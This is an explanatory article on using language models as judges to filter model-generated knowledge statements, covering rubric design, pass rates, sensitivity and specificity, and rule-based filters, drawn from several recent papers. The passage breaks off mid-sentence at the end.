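# Using a language model to judge generated knowledge statements: rubrics, yes-or-no filters and checks against human labels

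## Generated knowledge statements and why they are filtered

A generated knowledge statement is a short claim written by a language model that should convey one piece of knowledge, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937". Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They learn many facts in the process and will list as many as requested, but the lists also contain errors, unfinished lines and sentences that convey no knowledge, such as "This is an important concept". Researchers who collect thousands of statements therefore usually add a second model call to decide whether each one counts as knowledge.

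A model in this second role is a *judge*, and the written criteria it must apply are its *rubric*. A human annotator can work from the same rubric. The *validity filter* keeps the statements that the judge approves and discards the rest. The *pass rate* is the share of statements approved.

One reason to collect such statements is to find out what knowledge a model has. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) argue in *Beyond Questions* that the usual test, a fixed set of questions, can reveal only knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. Their benchmark contains 10,000 names and prompts a model for all its knowledge about each one. They released 1.98 million statements collected this way.

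The same kind of answer can fill a database. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 to extract 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their method asks for facts about one starting subject, then for facts about every named thing in the answers, and so on. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, turned the method into a browser tool. One of their showcase databases places the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base, when they are near the top. That entry has the same format as the correct ones around it. Claims that a check can't settle may be a bigger problem than outright errors. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. For one model, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, their check confirmed 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%.

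Researchers also use statements to build tests and train models. *Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mixes 21,525 true statements from textbooks with 21,494 false ones that a model wrote, and draws eight to ten at random for each exam question. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage and lists its implications, and each line of the list can become a training document. When GPT-4.1 wrote the lists, the first line was often something like "Sure, here is the list of implications:", so the experiment needed a rule to keep that line out of the training set.

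### From a topic to an audited statement

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, wanted to measure how much a model can state about a technical field before it runs out of things to say. They call each statement a "knowledge atom". It must be verifiable and fall into one of three categories from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification used in education research: factual (a definition or a figure), conceptual (a relationship or principle) or procedural (a method).

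Repeatedly asking "What else?" works badly because the model soon repeats itself. In the best strategy tested, the model first lists five sub-categories of the field, then splits each into five in response to another prompt, giving 25 narrow topics. For each topic, a further prompt requests complete, self-contained and precise statements, one per line. The questioning lasts at most 15 turns and stops earlier if a turn enlarges the collection by less than 1%, if fewer than 10% of its lines are new, or if it adds fewer than three new statements. This strategy produced about twenty times as many valid statements as "What else?".

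The next step deals with duplicates. An embedding model converts each statement into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.

- Above 0.92, the pipeline merges the two statements automatically.
- Between 0.70 and 0.92, a judge (the model DeepSeek-V3.1) reads both and decides whether one is redundant. If one gives more specific detail than the other, both stay.
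- Below 0.70, both stay without a check.

The judge is used because vectors handle negation and small technical differences poorly. For example, "X requires Y" and "X does not require Y" share nearly all their words. Such a pair can still bypass the judge if it scores above 0.92.

In the last stage, the audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 answers YES or NO for each surviving statement. It sees each statement on its own, with the name of the field and a rubric that requires accuracy, substance, precision and completeness.

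Yang and colleagues ran this process on Meta's Llama-3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and in three fields: deep learning, machine learning systems and probabilistic methods. The nine pairs of model and field produced 37,531 raw statements, of which 36,481 remained after merging and 31,495 after the audit. Averaged over the pairs, merging removed 2.9% and the audit 14.0%, so most of the filtering happened in the audit. The audit's rejection rate ranged from 7.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model on machine learning systems to 23.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model on probabilistic methods.

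### What the paper's "accuracy" and "recall" count

The paper compares models by two figures. The first has this definition:

Accuracy = valid statements ÷ unique statements

"Unique" statements are those left after merging, and "valid" ones are those the audit approved, so accuracy here is the judge's pass rate. This can differ from the share of statements that are true, because rejecting a true but bland statement lowers accuracy as much as rejecting a false one, and approving a false statement raises it.

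Some large conclusions depend on this accuracy figure. Average accuracy was 81.2% for the smallest Llama, 89.0% for the middle one and 87.7% for the largest. In probabilistic methods, a model that its maker had tuned for writing code scored 60.1%, against 81.0% for its general-purpose counterpart. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to "catastrophic forgetting" of knowledge unrelated to code. Their evidence is that one judge marked more of the code model's sentences NO, though their explanation could well be right.

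Measured accuracy also varies for no obvious reason. A later experiment compares Llama-3.1-8B with models from other companies, using the same three fields, questioning strategy and judge as the first. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy there averages 88.0%, almost seven points higher than in the first experiment and only one point below the 70-billion-parameter model. Because two runs of one model can differ this much, similar differences between models are a reason for caution.

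Recall is meant to capture breadth:

Recall = a model's valid statements ÷ the union of all compared models' valid statements

No complete answer key exists for deep learning, so the pooled statements from the compared models serve as one. The audit also affects this figure, because both counts include only approved statements.

In the comparison between companies, the three models produced 2,674, 3,405 and 2,915 valid statements about deep learning. Merging them across models reduced the total only from 8,994 to 8,919, so fewer than 1% matched. Three models trained on broadly similar text surely overlap more than that. Perhaps each run samples only a small fraction of the statements a model could generate, or perhaps the merging step misses many restatements. Either way, each model's recall in this experiment is close to its share of the combined statements, and a model can raise that share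 just by writing more statements that the judge will accept.

### Why people do not label everything

Human labels would settle which statements should pass the filter, but collecting them is expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, hired three professional annotators to check 1,952 claims from model answers against web pages. The work took 294 hours and cost $14,632, or about $7.50 a claim. At that rate, labeling the 36,481 unique Llama statements would take roughly 5,500 hours and cost about $274,000.

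That estimate is probably at the high end. In *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), people labelled about 350 claims an hour, and at that rate the Llama statements would take about 104 hours. But the *MUCH* claims were easier to check, because each was a short piece of an answer to a simple factual question and came with a Wikipedia page that contained the right answer. A statement about distributed training or Bayesian inference comes with no such page and needs a reader who knows the field. Two OpenAI models labelled the whole *MUCH* collection, about 34,000 claims, for roughly $50.

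A laboratory could spend a hundred hours checking statements by hand once, but every new model, prompt or field produces more statements to check. The comparison between companies alone added another 32,969 unique statements, and at 350 an hour, one person would need about 140 working years to check 100 million. Yang and colleagues therefore had people label 96 statements and used a language model to judge the rest.

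### Four outcomes, and why agreement misleads

Suppose a person has labelled 100 statements, and take those labels as correct for now. A judge then goes through the same 100. The numbers here are invented:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human label: valid** | 88 correct passes | 2 false rejections | 90 |
| **Human label: invalid** | 8 false passes | 2 correct rejections | 10 |
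| **Total** | 96 | 4 | 100 |

A *false pass* is a statement that the judge approves but a human labeled invalid. A *false rejection* is the reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge by two rates, defined in the standard way. *Sensitivity* is the share of valid statements that the judge approves, here 88 of 90, or 98%. *Specificity* is the share of invalid statements that it rejects, here 2 of 10, or 20%.

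The judge and the human agree on 90 of the 100 statements, but the judge passed eight of the ten invalid ones. Filtering therefore raised the share of valid statements only from 90% to just under 92% (88 of 96). A judge that approved everything would also reach 90% agreement, and so would a much better one that caught nine of the ten invalid statements and wrongly rejected nine valid ones. Agreement alone can't distinguish these three judges, although they would pass 96%, 100% and 82% of the statements.

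Because most of the statements are good, a judge can agree with the human labels most of the time and still miss every bad statement. The rarer the bad statements are, the less its agreement drops when it misses them all.

Real judges behave like the one in the table, at least on related tasks. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged model-written feedback on students' faulty programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most judges approved over 96% of the valid items but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

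Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found the same pattern with newer models. They used 348 pairs of English sentences, with one sentence in each pair labeled as more acceptable. In 19 bad pairs, human readers did not support the label. Models that had to choose the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of all pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. The models caught 9% to 20% of the bad pairs. A single human reader caught 47% but agreed with the majority on only 87% of all pairs, so anyone choosing a validator by agreement would have picked the models.

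Grammar and programming feedback are not knowledge statements, and a judge with a different rubric may instead reject too much. The same arithmetic still applies, and it bears on how Yang and colleagues defend their comparisons. They argue that because every model faces the same judge and thresholds, relative differences hold up even if another judge would change the absolute counts. If the judge in the table assesses a weaker model, with 80 valid statements in 100 instead of 90, the same error rates lead it to approve about 78 of the valid statements and 16 of the 20 invalid ones. The weaker model's pass rate is then 94%, against 96% for the stronger model. The stronger model still ranks higher, but a real gap of ten points has shrunk to two. Even the ranking is reliable only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' statements, and those rates may differ if a small model tends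 to be vague and a large one tends to be precise and wrong.

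## What the judging prompt says, line by line

The audit prompt that Yang and colleagues wrote has fewer than 200 words. In order, it contains:

- a role: senior research scientist in the field under study, such as deep learning
- a task: decide whether the statement is a substantive piece of technical knowledge
- three admissible kinds of knowledge: factual (definitions, technical details, "discrete bits of information"), conceptual (principles, theories, models, relationships) and procedural (algorithms, methods, implementation steps, formulas)
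- four conditions for YES, which must all hold: the statement is factually correct, gives actual information, uses the field's language correctly, and forms a full sentence or proposition
- three grounds for NO: introductory fluff such as "Data quality is important", "meta-knowledge" in the sense of statements about the field's development, and structural fragments such as headers and titles
- the statement itself, followed by the order to answer only YES or NO

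### The role and the three kinds of knowledge

The role line sets the judge's level of expertise and is the only line that names the field. Yang and colleagues call this stage "domain relevance auditing", yet no line requires a statement to belong to the domain. Suppose a model listing facts about deep learning writes "TCP opens a connection with a three-way handshake". The sentence is true, informative, correctly worded and complete, it describes a procedure, and none of the grounds for NO covers it. A judge following the rubric literally would answer YES, counting a fact about internet protocols as knowledge of deep learning. A judge that treats the role line as a restriction to the field would answer NO. Statements this far off topic are probably rare when the generator has a narrow topic. The boundary is less clear in machine learning systems, where facts about networks, storage and graphics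 chips may or may not belong.

The seniority could matter too. The generation prompt asks for "fundamental" points, and "Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss" is certainly fundamental, but a senior scientist may find it too obvious to count. Yang and colleagues report no test of a reworded audit prompt, so the job title's effect on the verdicts is unknown. They did reword the generator's prompts, replacing "subject matter expert" with "domain specialist" and "knowledge points" with "knowledge statements", and the number of raw statements rose from 4,567 to 4,857, an increase of 6.3%. Some of that may be chance variation between runs, but the possibility that two synonyms affected the output is a reason to test the audit prompt the same way.

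The list of admissible kinds mostly broadens what the judge counts as knowledge. Without it, a judge might accept facts with figures but reject a principle or a method. The list excludes very little, because "discrete bits of information" covers almost any informative sentence. The paper's definition of a knowledge atom uses the formula for attention scores as its example of factual knowledge, but the audit prompt puts formulas under procedural knowledge. This inconsistency matters only if the judge reports which kind it found, for example to test whether a coding model has more procedural knowledge than a general one.

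### Four conditions for YES

The condition on truth is a single sentence, and it leaves open how much unstated context a reader may fill in. One statement that Yang and colleagues present as acceptable gives the default settings of Adam, a standard training algorithm, as β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Those are the defaults in the software library PyTorch, but in Keras, another library, the default ε is 10⁻⁷. Most experts would accept the statement, but a pedantic one might reject it, and either could cite the requirement of factual correctness.

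The paper defines an atom as a "discrete" statement, but the audit doesn't test for that. The rubric limits how general a statement may be, but not how many facts it may contain. If one of three facts in a sentence is wrong, the judge should presumably reject the whole sentence, including the two correct facts. If all three are right, the sentence counts once, so a model that writes one fact per line can score three times as many valid statements as a model that writes the same facts three to a sentence.

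The condition on substance requires the judge to reject meta-statements but doesn't define the term. Elsewhere in the paper it means sentences like "This is important", but later in the prompt "meta-knowledge" means statements about how the field developed. In ordinary usage, metaknowledge is knowledge about knowledge. The judge must infer which of these to reject, and the safest guess may be all of them.

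Technical precision has the weakest wording. A statement "should" use the field's language correctly, while the other three conditions use "must", although the heading above them makes all four compulsory. The line is also more about vocabulary than exactness. "Dropout usually improves generalization" satisfies it as written because both technical terms are used correctly, even though the statement leaves out when, by how much and compared with what. The Adam example is much more precise, with three exact values.

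The completeness condition covers only grammar. "It halves the memory needed for the optimizer's state" is a complete, coherent sentence, but nobody can check it without knowing what "it" refers to. The generator has instructions to write self-contained statements, but the audit has no matching condition, so no line clearly applies when a statement isn't self-contained. The judge could still answer NO because the sentence can't be verified, or YES because some technique fits the description.

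### Three grounds for NO

Falsehood is not one of the three grounds for NO, so a false statement gets a NO only because it fails the first condition for YES. The three grounds are fluff, field history and fragments, which a reader can often spot without knowing whether the sentence is true. The paper's summary of invalid content also leaves out falsehood. It lists meta-statements, generic assertions and incomplete fragments, but then states that the stage excludes hallucinations as well. A judge that follows the prompt exactly can still reject falsehoods, but most of the wording is about empty sentences, and the judge may well be better at catching those.

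The ban on statements about field development can contradict the conditions for YES. For example, "Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced the Adam optimizer in 2014" is a discrete bit of information that is true, specific, correctly worded and complete, but it is also a statement about the development of the field. The note above the grounds for NO, "Reject these", suggests that the ban takes precedence, but the prompt has no explicit rule for such conflicts.

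The line was probably meant to exclude sentences like "Deep learning has advanced rapidly in recent years", which should be rejected, but its wording also covers dated facts about who did what. Sentences that combine such facts with technical content are harder to judge. "Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square" has a date and a mechanism, and a judge could reasonably approve it while rejecting a sentence that gave only the date. Banning only remarks about progress that name no method, result or date would remove most of the conflict.

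This matters less in a count of technical knowledge, where names and dates are arguably trivia, than in a general database like GPTKB, which is largely meant to store facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937". The prompt would suit such a database better without the line.

### What the judge does not receive

The generator writes each statement under one of 25 narrow subtopics, but the judge receives only the broad field. Suppose a model writes "The lower bound is tight when the approximation equals the true posterior" under "variational inference", a family of methods for approximating probability distributions. The statement is correct for a particular bound, but a reader who knows only that the field is probabilistic methods has to guess which one. The generator is also instructed to be specific to its subtopic, and the judge can't check that without knowing the subtopic.

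Yang and colleagues may have done this because they used one audit prompt to compare several questioning strategies, and the simpler strategies have no subtopics to pass on. The human annotators who later checked the audit also saw only the statement and the field, so we can't tell from their labels how many verdicts would change with more context.

The judge also gets no source text, so it must rely on what it learned in training. The prompt's only worked example is the one line about data quality. To show readers where the boundary lies, the paper includes three pairs of accepted and rejected statements, one for each kind of knowledge, which would have been easy to add to the prompt. One of the rejected statements is "Deep learning uses optimizers", with a note that it is too generic.

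The prompt gives no default answer for claims the judge can't assess. The judge must choose YES or NO even for a niche claim it has never encountered. Such cases shouldn't be rare, since the narrow subtopics are meant to reach obscure knowledge.

### A standard shared with the generator

Yang and colleagues say the same three kinds of knowledge govern both the writing and the judging of statements, but the generation prompt in their appendix asks only for a "factual statement" and doesn't mention conceptual or procedural knowledge. It also requires complete sentences that are precise, accurate and not generic, without headers or numbering, and the judging prompt has a matching criterion for each of these requirements. The generator's statements must also be self-contained and fit the subtopic, but the judging prompt has no criterion for either.

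This overlap helps keep the statements similar in size and level of detail. If the generator could answer in headings or whole paragraphs, the judge would reject real knowledge because of its format, and scores would not be comparable between models with different writing styles. With shared criteria, each model is at least instructed to write the kind of sentence the judge accepts.

The benefit doesn't extend to every comparison in the paper, because only the winning strategy, which uses a tree of subtopics, had most of the audit's criteria in its instructions. The baseline strategy asks the model to list "atomic knowledge points" as bullet points, then asks what else there is. Another strategy has the model play several experts and asks each for five niche points. Neither prompt requires complete sentences. Some of the winning strategy's advantage in valid statements may come from this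 difference, but it can't be the main explanation for a gap of about twenty to one. Even if the audit had rejected half of the baseline's lines purely for their format, the gap would still be about ten to one.

Giving the generator and the judge the same standard doesn't provide an independent check. For example, the inventors of batch normalization, a technique for stabilizing training, proposed that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift". Many tutorials repeated that explanation, and later experiments cast serious doubt on it. A model told to be accurate may still write the claim because it appeared so often in its training data, and a judge told to check accuracy was probably trained on it just as often. Repeating the demand for accuracy adds no information about batch normalization. That has to come from a source, or from a judge that has information the generator lacks.

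Any independence the audit has comes from using a different model as judge. In the comparison between companies, DeepSeek made both the judge and one of the three audited models. That model doesn't seem to have benefited, since its pass rate was the lowest of the three in two of the three fields.

### Two other filters

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, wanted to find out whether a language model's predictions fit together logically. For example, a model that treats a golden retriever as a dog should also treat it as a mammal. A program made the test items by slotting entries from two databases of linked facts into sentence templates, and some of the results were odd or ambiguous. A small OpenAI model then checked each item against four named yes-or-no criteria:

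- The sentences are grammatically natural.
- Every term has a single meaning. "Bat" fails because it could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
- The subjects are real and well known.
- All the facts are true.

Each criterion comes with a reason, which makes it easier to see whether it suits another project. Subjects must be well known because it would be unfair to test a model on entries it has probably never seen. Yang and colleagues want the obscure knowledge that this criterion removes. The single-meaning criterion would be useful to them, though, because words like "kernel" mean different things in different parts of machine learning.

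Naming a criterion in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it. Richardson and colleagues give "Hesperocyparis Goveniana is a type of cypress" as an example from their finished test, which doesn't seem to meet the criterion that subjects be well known.

*DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to teach a model the contents of new documents, which required clean question-and-answer pairs about two IBM technical manuals. To filter the pairs, Llama-3.1-70B gave each one up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clarity and 3 for usefulness, with a short explanation for each score. Only pairs with all 10 points stayed. This cut-off turns the scale into a yes-or-no rule with four conditions, much like the audit prompt, but the scores and explanations can also show why a pair failed.

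| | Yang and colleagues | Richardson and colleagues | Bhushan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item** | One statement | Several linked facts | A question and its answer |
| **Criteria** | Truth, substance, precision, completeness | Grammar, single meaning, well-known subject, truth | Accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness |
| **Verdict** | One YES or NO | Pass or fail on each criterion | Points and a reason for each criterion |
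| **Item stays if** | The answer is YES | All four criteria pass | The total is 10 |
| **Share removed** | 14% | 45% | 31% |

The shares removed don't show which filter is strictest, because the raw material differed so much.

Bhushan and colleagues adapted their prompt from Meta's *Synthetic Data Kit*, a tool for producing training data, and some of the inherited wording fits their task poorly. "Usefulness" means value for model learning, although these pairs were for testing. "Relevance" means relevance to content, although the judge sees only the pairs and none of the manuals' text. Meta's example configuration sets the cut-off at 7. With the point values above, a factually wrong answer with full marks for everything else would reach that cut-off with exactly 7 points. Bhushan and colleagues require all 10 points, which rules out such an answer.

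Both teams compared their filters with human judgement. Two people reviewed 50 items from each of Richardson and colleagues' five sets, and in every set each reviewer accepted at least 88% of the items that the filter kept. The filter was stricter than the reviewers on four of the five sets. In one of these, the reviewers accepted 39 items and the filter accepted 22, so it rejected at least 17 that they had both accepted. This is a small loss for a test set, because the program can always make more items, but in a study that counts what a model knows, those items would be wrongly left out.

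Experts had marked 24 of 100 sampled pairs from the IBM questions as ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or dependent on missing context. The filter removed about 71% of these. Bhushan and colleagues don't report how many good pairs it removed, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If the samples of 50 pairs per manual are typical, about 760 of the 2,694 pairs were ill-formed, and the filter removed about 540 of them. It removed 827 pairs in total, so about 290 of the removed pairs, or a third, were ones the experts would not have called ill-formed. Some of those may have deserved removal for wrong answers, which the experts' label didn't cover. By the same estimate, about 12% of the remaining pairs were still ill-formed.

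### Six choices in every judging prompt

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that researchers usually make these choices by intuition, and that detailed prompts with examples changed judges' leniency far more than their accuracy. If the prompt leaves a choice out, the judge makes it instead, perhaps differently from one statement to the next.

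- Criteria: the prompt can name the qualities that count, define them and fix which wins in a conflict. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models, both old by now, score open-ended answers from 1 to 5. When they deleted the written criteria, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.67 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.64 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-70B.
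- Context: the judge can see the statement alone, or also the field, the subtopic, the question that prompted it and the neighbouring statements. More context makes pronouns and ambiguous terms easier to resolve. It can also hide a fault, because a statement that makes sense only beside its subtopic is not self-contained.
- Examples: a prompt can show accepted and rejected statements, ideally close to the boundary. Examples that merely show the output format are a different thing, and can mislead. The three sample ratings in the prompt of Bhushan and colleagues total 8, 8 and 9, so a judge that copied them would fail every pair. Evidently it seldom did, since about 69% of the pairs got full marks.
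- Evidence: the judge can work from memory or from a supplied text. Yamauchi and colleagues also tried deleting the reference answer, a model answer worth full marks. The correlation fell to 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for Llama, a smaller loss than from deleting the criteria. With both gone it dropped to 0.49 and 0.35. A reference answer is a luxury that generated knowledge statements rarely have, which puts more weight on the criteria.
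- Answer format: the options include one word, a verdict for each criterion, and points with reasons. In the same experiments, asking GPT-4o to reason before scoring made almost no difference when it had both criteria and a reference answer (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without). With neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.49. A judge with a vague rubric and no source is closer to that second situation.
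- Doubt: a prompt can allow "unsure" as an answer, or name a default for claims that the judge can't settle. Defaulting to NO keeps out more false statements and loses more true ones. Suppose the judge is unsure about one statement in ten. Sending all of those to YES instead of NO would then raise the pass rate by ten points, which is more than the eight points between the smallest Llama and the middle one.

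## Detecting meta-statements, generic statements and fragments

Some statements should fail a validity filter even though nothing in them is false. They have at least one of four defects, and a judge, human or model, can test for each one separately:

| Defect | Test | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragment:** a heading, list pointer or unfinished sentence | Put "It is true that" in front. The result isn't a sentence. | "Key advantages of dropout:" |
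| **Not self-contained:** a full sentence that depends on missing text | Show it alone to someone who knows the field. They can't tell what to check. | "The method above halves memory use." |
| **Meta-statement:** a remark about a topic's importance or about the text | Cross out the remark. No claim about the subject is left. | "Attention deserves careful study." |
| **Generic statement:** a true sentence too general to inform | Ask whether the intended reader would have assumed it already. They would. | "Deep learning is useful." |

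The tests work best when the check for fragments comes first, because a fragment contains no claim to assess. For example, nobody can decide whether "It halves memory use" is informative without knowing what "it" is.

### Hard cases

"Adam: default learning rate 0.001" is a fragment because it has no verb, but any expert can add the missing "has a" and recover a fact. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, discuss a list item that is harder to repair, "Investing in renewable energy sources." This could be advice or a description of something a company did, and a reader can tell which only from the line that introduced the list.

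Missing context is hard to notice when no word in the sentence points to it. Another of their examples, "The unemployment rate decreased in California", lacks a date. In *GenericsKB*, a database of general facts, Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) contrast "Murder is illegal" with "Parking is illegal". The two sentences have the same grammar, but the second must be about a particular place, and a judge needs some knowledge of the world to see that.

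The opposite mistake is to demand unnecessary context. A sentence saying that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped George W. Bush become president doesn't need to name the court, because only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim from true to false, or the reverse.

Corrections are the hard case when detecting meta-statements. "It is inaccurate to claim that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift" is about another claim, but it also conveys something about batch normalization. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check chatbot conversations against reference documents. Its prompt excludes filler, meta-statements such as "good question", and any sentence that evaluates another statement, which would rule out the batch normalization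 example. Excluding evaluations makes sense in a chat, because a reference document can't support "that earlier answer was wrong". In a collection of technical knowledge, the same rule would remove corrections of common errors, which may be among the collection's most useful entries.

The prompt in *RankJudge* also has the model skip meta-statements, while the audit by Yang and colleagues rejects them, and this difference affects measured accuracy. Suppose a model writes 100 lines, of which 80 are valid, 10 are false and 10 are filler. Its accuracy is 80% if filler counts as rejected, but 89% (80 out of 90) if the researchers drop filler before counting. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) also drops filler first, removing rhetorical questions, speculation and metacommentary from peer reviews before checking the reviewers' remaining claims against the paper. Either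 convention is defensible, but counting filler as a failure makes a model that writes more of it look less knowledgeable.

### The three rejected examples

Yang and colleagues give a short reason for the rejection in each of their three example pairs. They presumably wrote these reasons themselves, since the judge's answer is a single word.

In the simplest pair, on concepts, the accepted statement explains how attention, a mechanism in most language models, combines values according to how well a query matches each key. The rejected statement is "This is an important concept in NLP" (natural language processing), with the reason "meta-statement". That reason is correct, but the sentence also isn't self-contained, because "This" has no referent. Replacing "This" with "Attention" would make it self-contained but still a meta-statement. The revised sentence would be a better example for a prompt,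 because a judge couldn't attribute the rejection to the pronoun.

In the pair on facts, the accepted statement lists Adam's default settings and the rejected one is "Deep learning uses optimizers". An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. The rejected statement is true and complete, and it uses both technical terms correctly, so the only reason to exclude it is that it isn't informative. Whether it is informative depends on the assumed reader. A student in the first week of a course might learn something from it, but a researcher wouldn't. Many other statements, such as "Adam adapts the step size for each weight", would be new to most students but obvious to most researchers. The audit prompt doesn't specify a reader, and its senior scientist could judge what would inform either a student or a colleague.

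Other prompts also leave the reader unspecified. The rewriting prompt in *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, favors new information over common knowledge. Its example of a testable claim is "Neural networks outperform decision trees in image classification tasks". That might be new to a biologist, but machine learning researchers have taken it for granted for over a decade.

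A judge can test whether a statement is generic without choosing a reader by swapping its subject. "Logistic regression uses optimizers" is also true, so the original sentence conveys little that is particular to deep learning. The test also catches "Data quality is important", which holds in any field. But it misses "Neural networks contain layers", which is false of most other subjects even though a researcher would learn nothing from it. A rubric that specifies a reader, such as "someone who has taken one course in the field", would catch all three.

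The filter has to reject some true sentences, because otherwise a model could easily pass it by writing trivial ones. *Core* (2024) describes this problem for factual precision, the share of a text's claims that evidence supports. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can score 100%. The merging step in Yang and colleagues' pipeline would catch the repetition, but not a list of different trivial statements such as "Deep learning uses data" and "Deep learning uses computers".

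The pair on procedures is the strangest. The accepted statement gives the rule for gradient clipping, a way to keep training stable: when the gradient's length exceeds a threshold θ, rescale it to length θ. The rejected statement is "You should clip gradients during training", for the stated reason "advice fragment, not a complete procedure". But this is a full sentence and passes the "It is true that" test. Neither the audit prompt's completeness line nor its ban on fragments explains the rejection.

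The stated reason combines two other objections, that the sentence is advice and that it leaves out how to clip. A judge's verdicts on two variants would show which objection it applies. "You should rescale the gradient to length θ whenever it is longer than θ" is still advice but contains the whole procedure. "Training often includes gradient clipping" isn't advice but gives as little detail as the original.

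Both objections are reasonable, though the prompt addresses neither. Whether someone should clip gradients depends on the model and the goal, so the advice is hard to call true or false. The sentence also has so little detail that anyone who trains networks would find it generic. It is less clear how much detail a procedure needs. The example in the paper's definition of procedural knowledge describes clipping as rescaling above a threshold, without giving the formula.

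### Three meanings of "complete"

"Complete" means a full sentence in the audit prompt and a full procedure in the note on gradient clipping. Liang and colleagues use it in a third way in *Encyclo-K*, their collection of textbook statements. Their specification has these requirements:

- Independence and completeness: a statement stands as its own unit of knowledge, without references to outside chapters, paragraphs or formulas, and describes its subject completely.
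- Clarity: it keeps its meaning away from the book, which rules out phrases like "our country" and "this region".
- Conciseness: it contains no leftovers such as formula numbers.

A complete description of a subject can be long. The statements average 334 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one example about ordered sets starts with the definition of an order and ends with the conditions under which a set has a least upper bound. The statement "Gradient clipping rescales long gradients" would meet the audit prompt's completeness requirement but fall well short of this one.

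The specification doesn't require a statement to be informative, presumably because a textbook author has already decided what is worth including. The annotators therefore needed no expertise in the subject, since anyone can see that "this region" or "equation 4.2" refers to something missing. Omissions are harder to spot in technical language. An outsider wouldn't notice that the earlier example about a tight lower bound doesn't name the bound.

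After excluding statements with images, Liang and colleagues removed 642 that contained chapter references, formula numbers or chemical equations, and 127 with ambiguous meanings. Together these were about 3.4% of the statements at that stage. In *ClaimDB* (2026), judges flagged a similarly low 1.7% of model-written claims as not self-contained. Neither figure includes statements that the checks missed.

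### What plain code can catch

Code can find many fragments using very little compute. A line that ends with a colon or consists of a web address seldom states a fact. A grammar parser, a program that labels the parts of a sentence, can detect a missing verb, and a word search can find phrases such as "see chapter 3" or "the method above".

To build *GenericsKB*, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues applied 27 such rules to 1.7 billion sentences, mostly from educational websites, and about 3.4 million passed. "Generic" here is the linguists' term for a statement about a whole category, such as "Tigers are striped". Such statements can be very informative. Among other things, the rules required a sentence to end with a period, have a verb as its grammatical root, and contain no digits, negations, personal pronouns or words like "should".

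The rules removed over 99% of the raw text, and crowdworkers then labeled 10,000 of the remaining sentences as useful general truths or not. They had to reject sentences that don't stand on their own ("Free parking is provided") and vague ones ("All cats are essentially cats"), along with opinions, errors and facts about companies. Where the two labels for a sentence agreed, about two thirds were "no".

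In the three pairs from Yang and colleagues, these rules would reject "You should clip gradients during training" because it contains "should" and "This is an important concept in NLP" because it starts with "This". "Deep learning uses optimizers" would most likely pass. The rules would also reject at least two of the three good statements, because Adam's settings and the symbol for the gradient's length, L₂, contain digits. Losing good statements is a serious problem when counting what a model knows, though it hardly matters to someone who can choose from a billion sentences.

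Rules also need changes for each field. *CookingSense* (2024) reused the 27 rules for statements about food. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (2022) adapted them for facts about cultures, but dropped the rule against names of people for religions because it would have removed sentences about Buddha and Jesus. The same rule could remove useful statements about probabilistic methods, where the names Bayes and Markov are common.

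A program can easily find "it" or "its", but rejecting every statement that contains them would remove good ones. The accepted statement on gradient clipping contains "its", which refers to the gradient in the same sentence, and the "it" in "It is hard to train very deep networks" refers to nothing. It is safer to let code delete only obvious junk and send other suspicious lines to a judge. Generic statements always need a judge, because their grammar doesn't distinguish them from specific ones.

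### How often models miss these defects

Few studies measure errors on each defect separately. The audit doesn't break down the statements it removed by reason, and the experts gave ill-formed IBM questions a single label that covered several defects. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a model rated extracted claims from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.6. To get the top rating, a claim had to both follow from its source and be understandable on its own, so the correlation doesn't show how well the model detects missing context.

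The most detailed figures come from Metropolitansky and Larson, who built a method called Claimify for extracting claims from a model's answer to a question. It has four stages:

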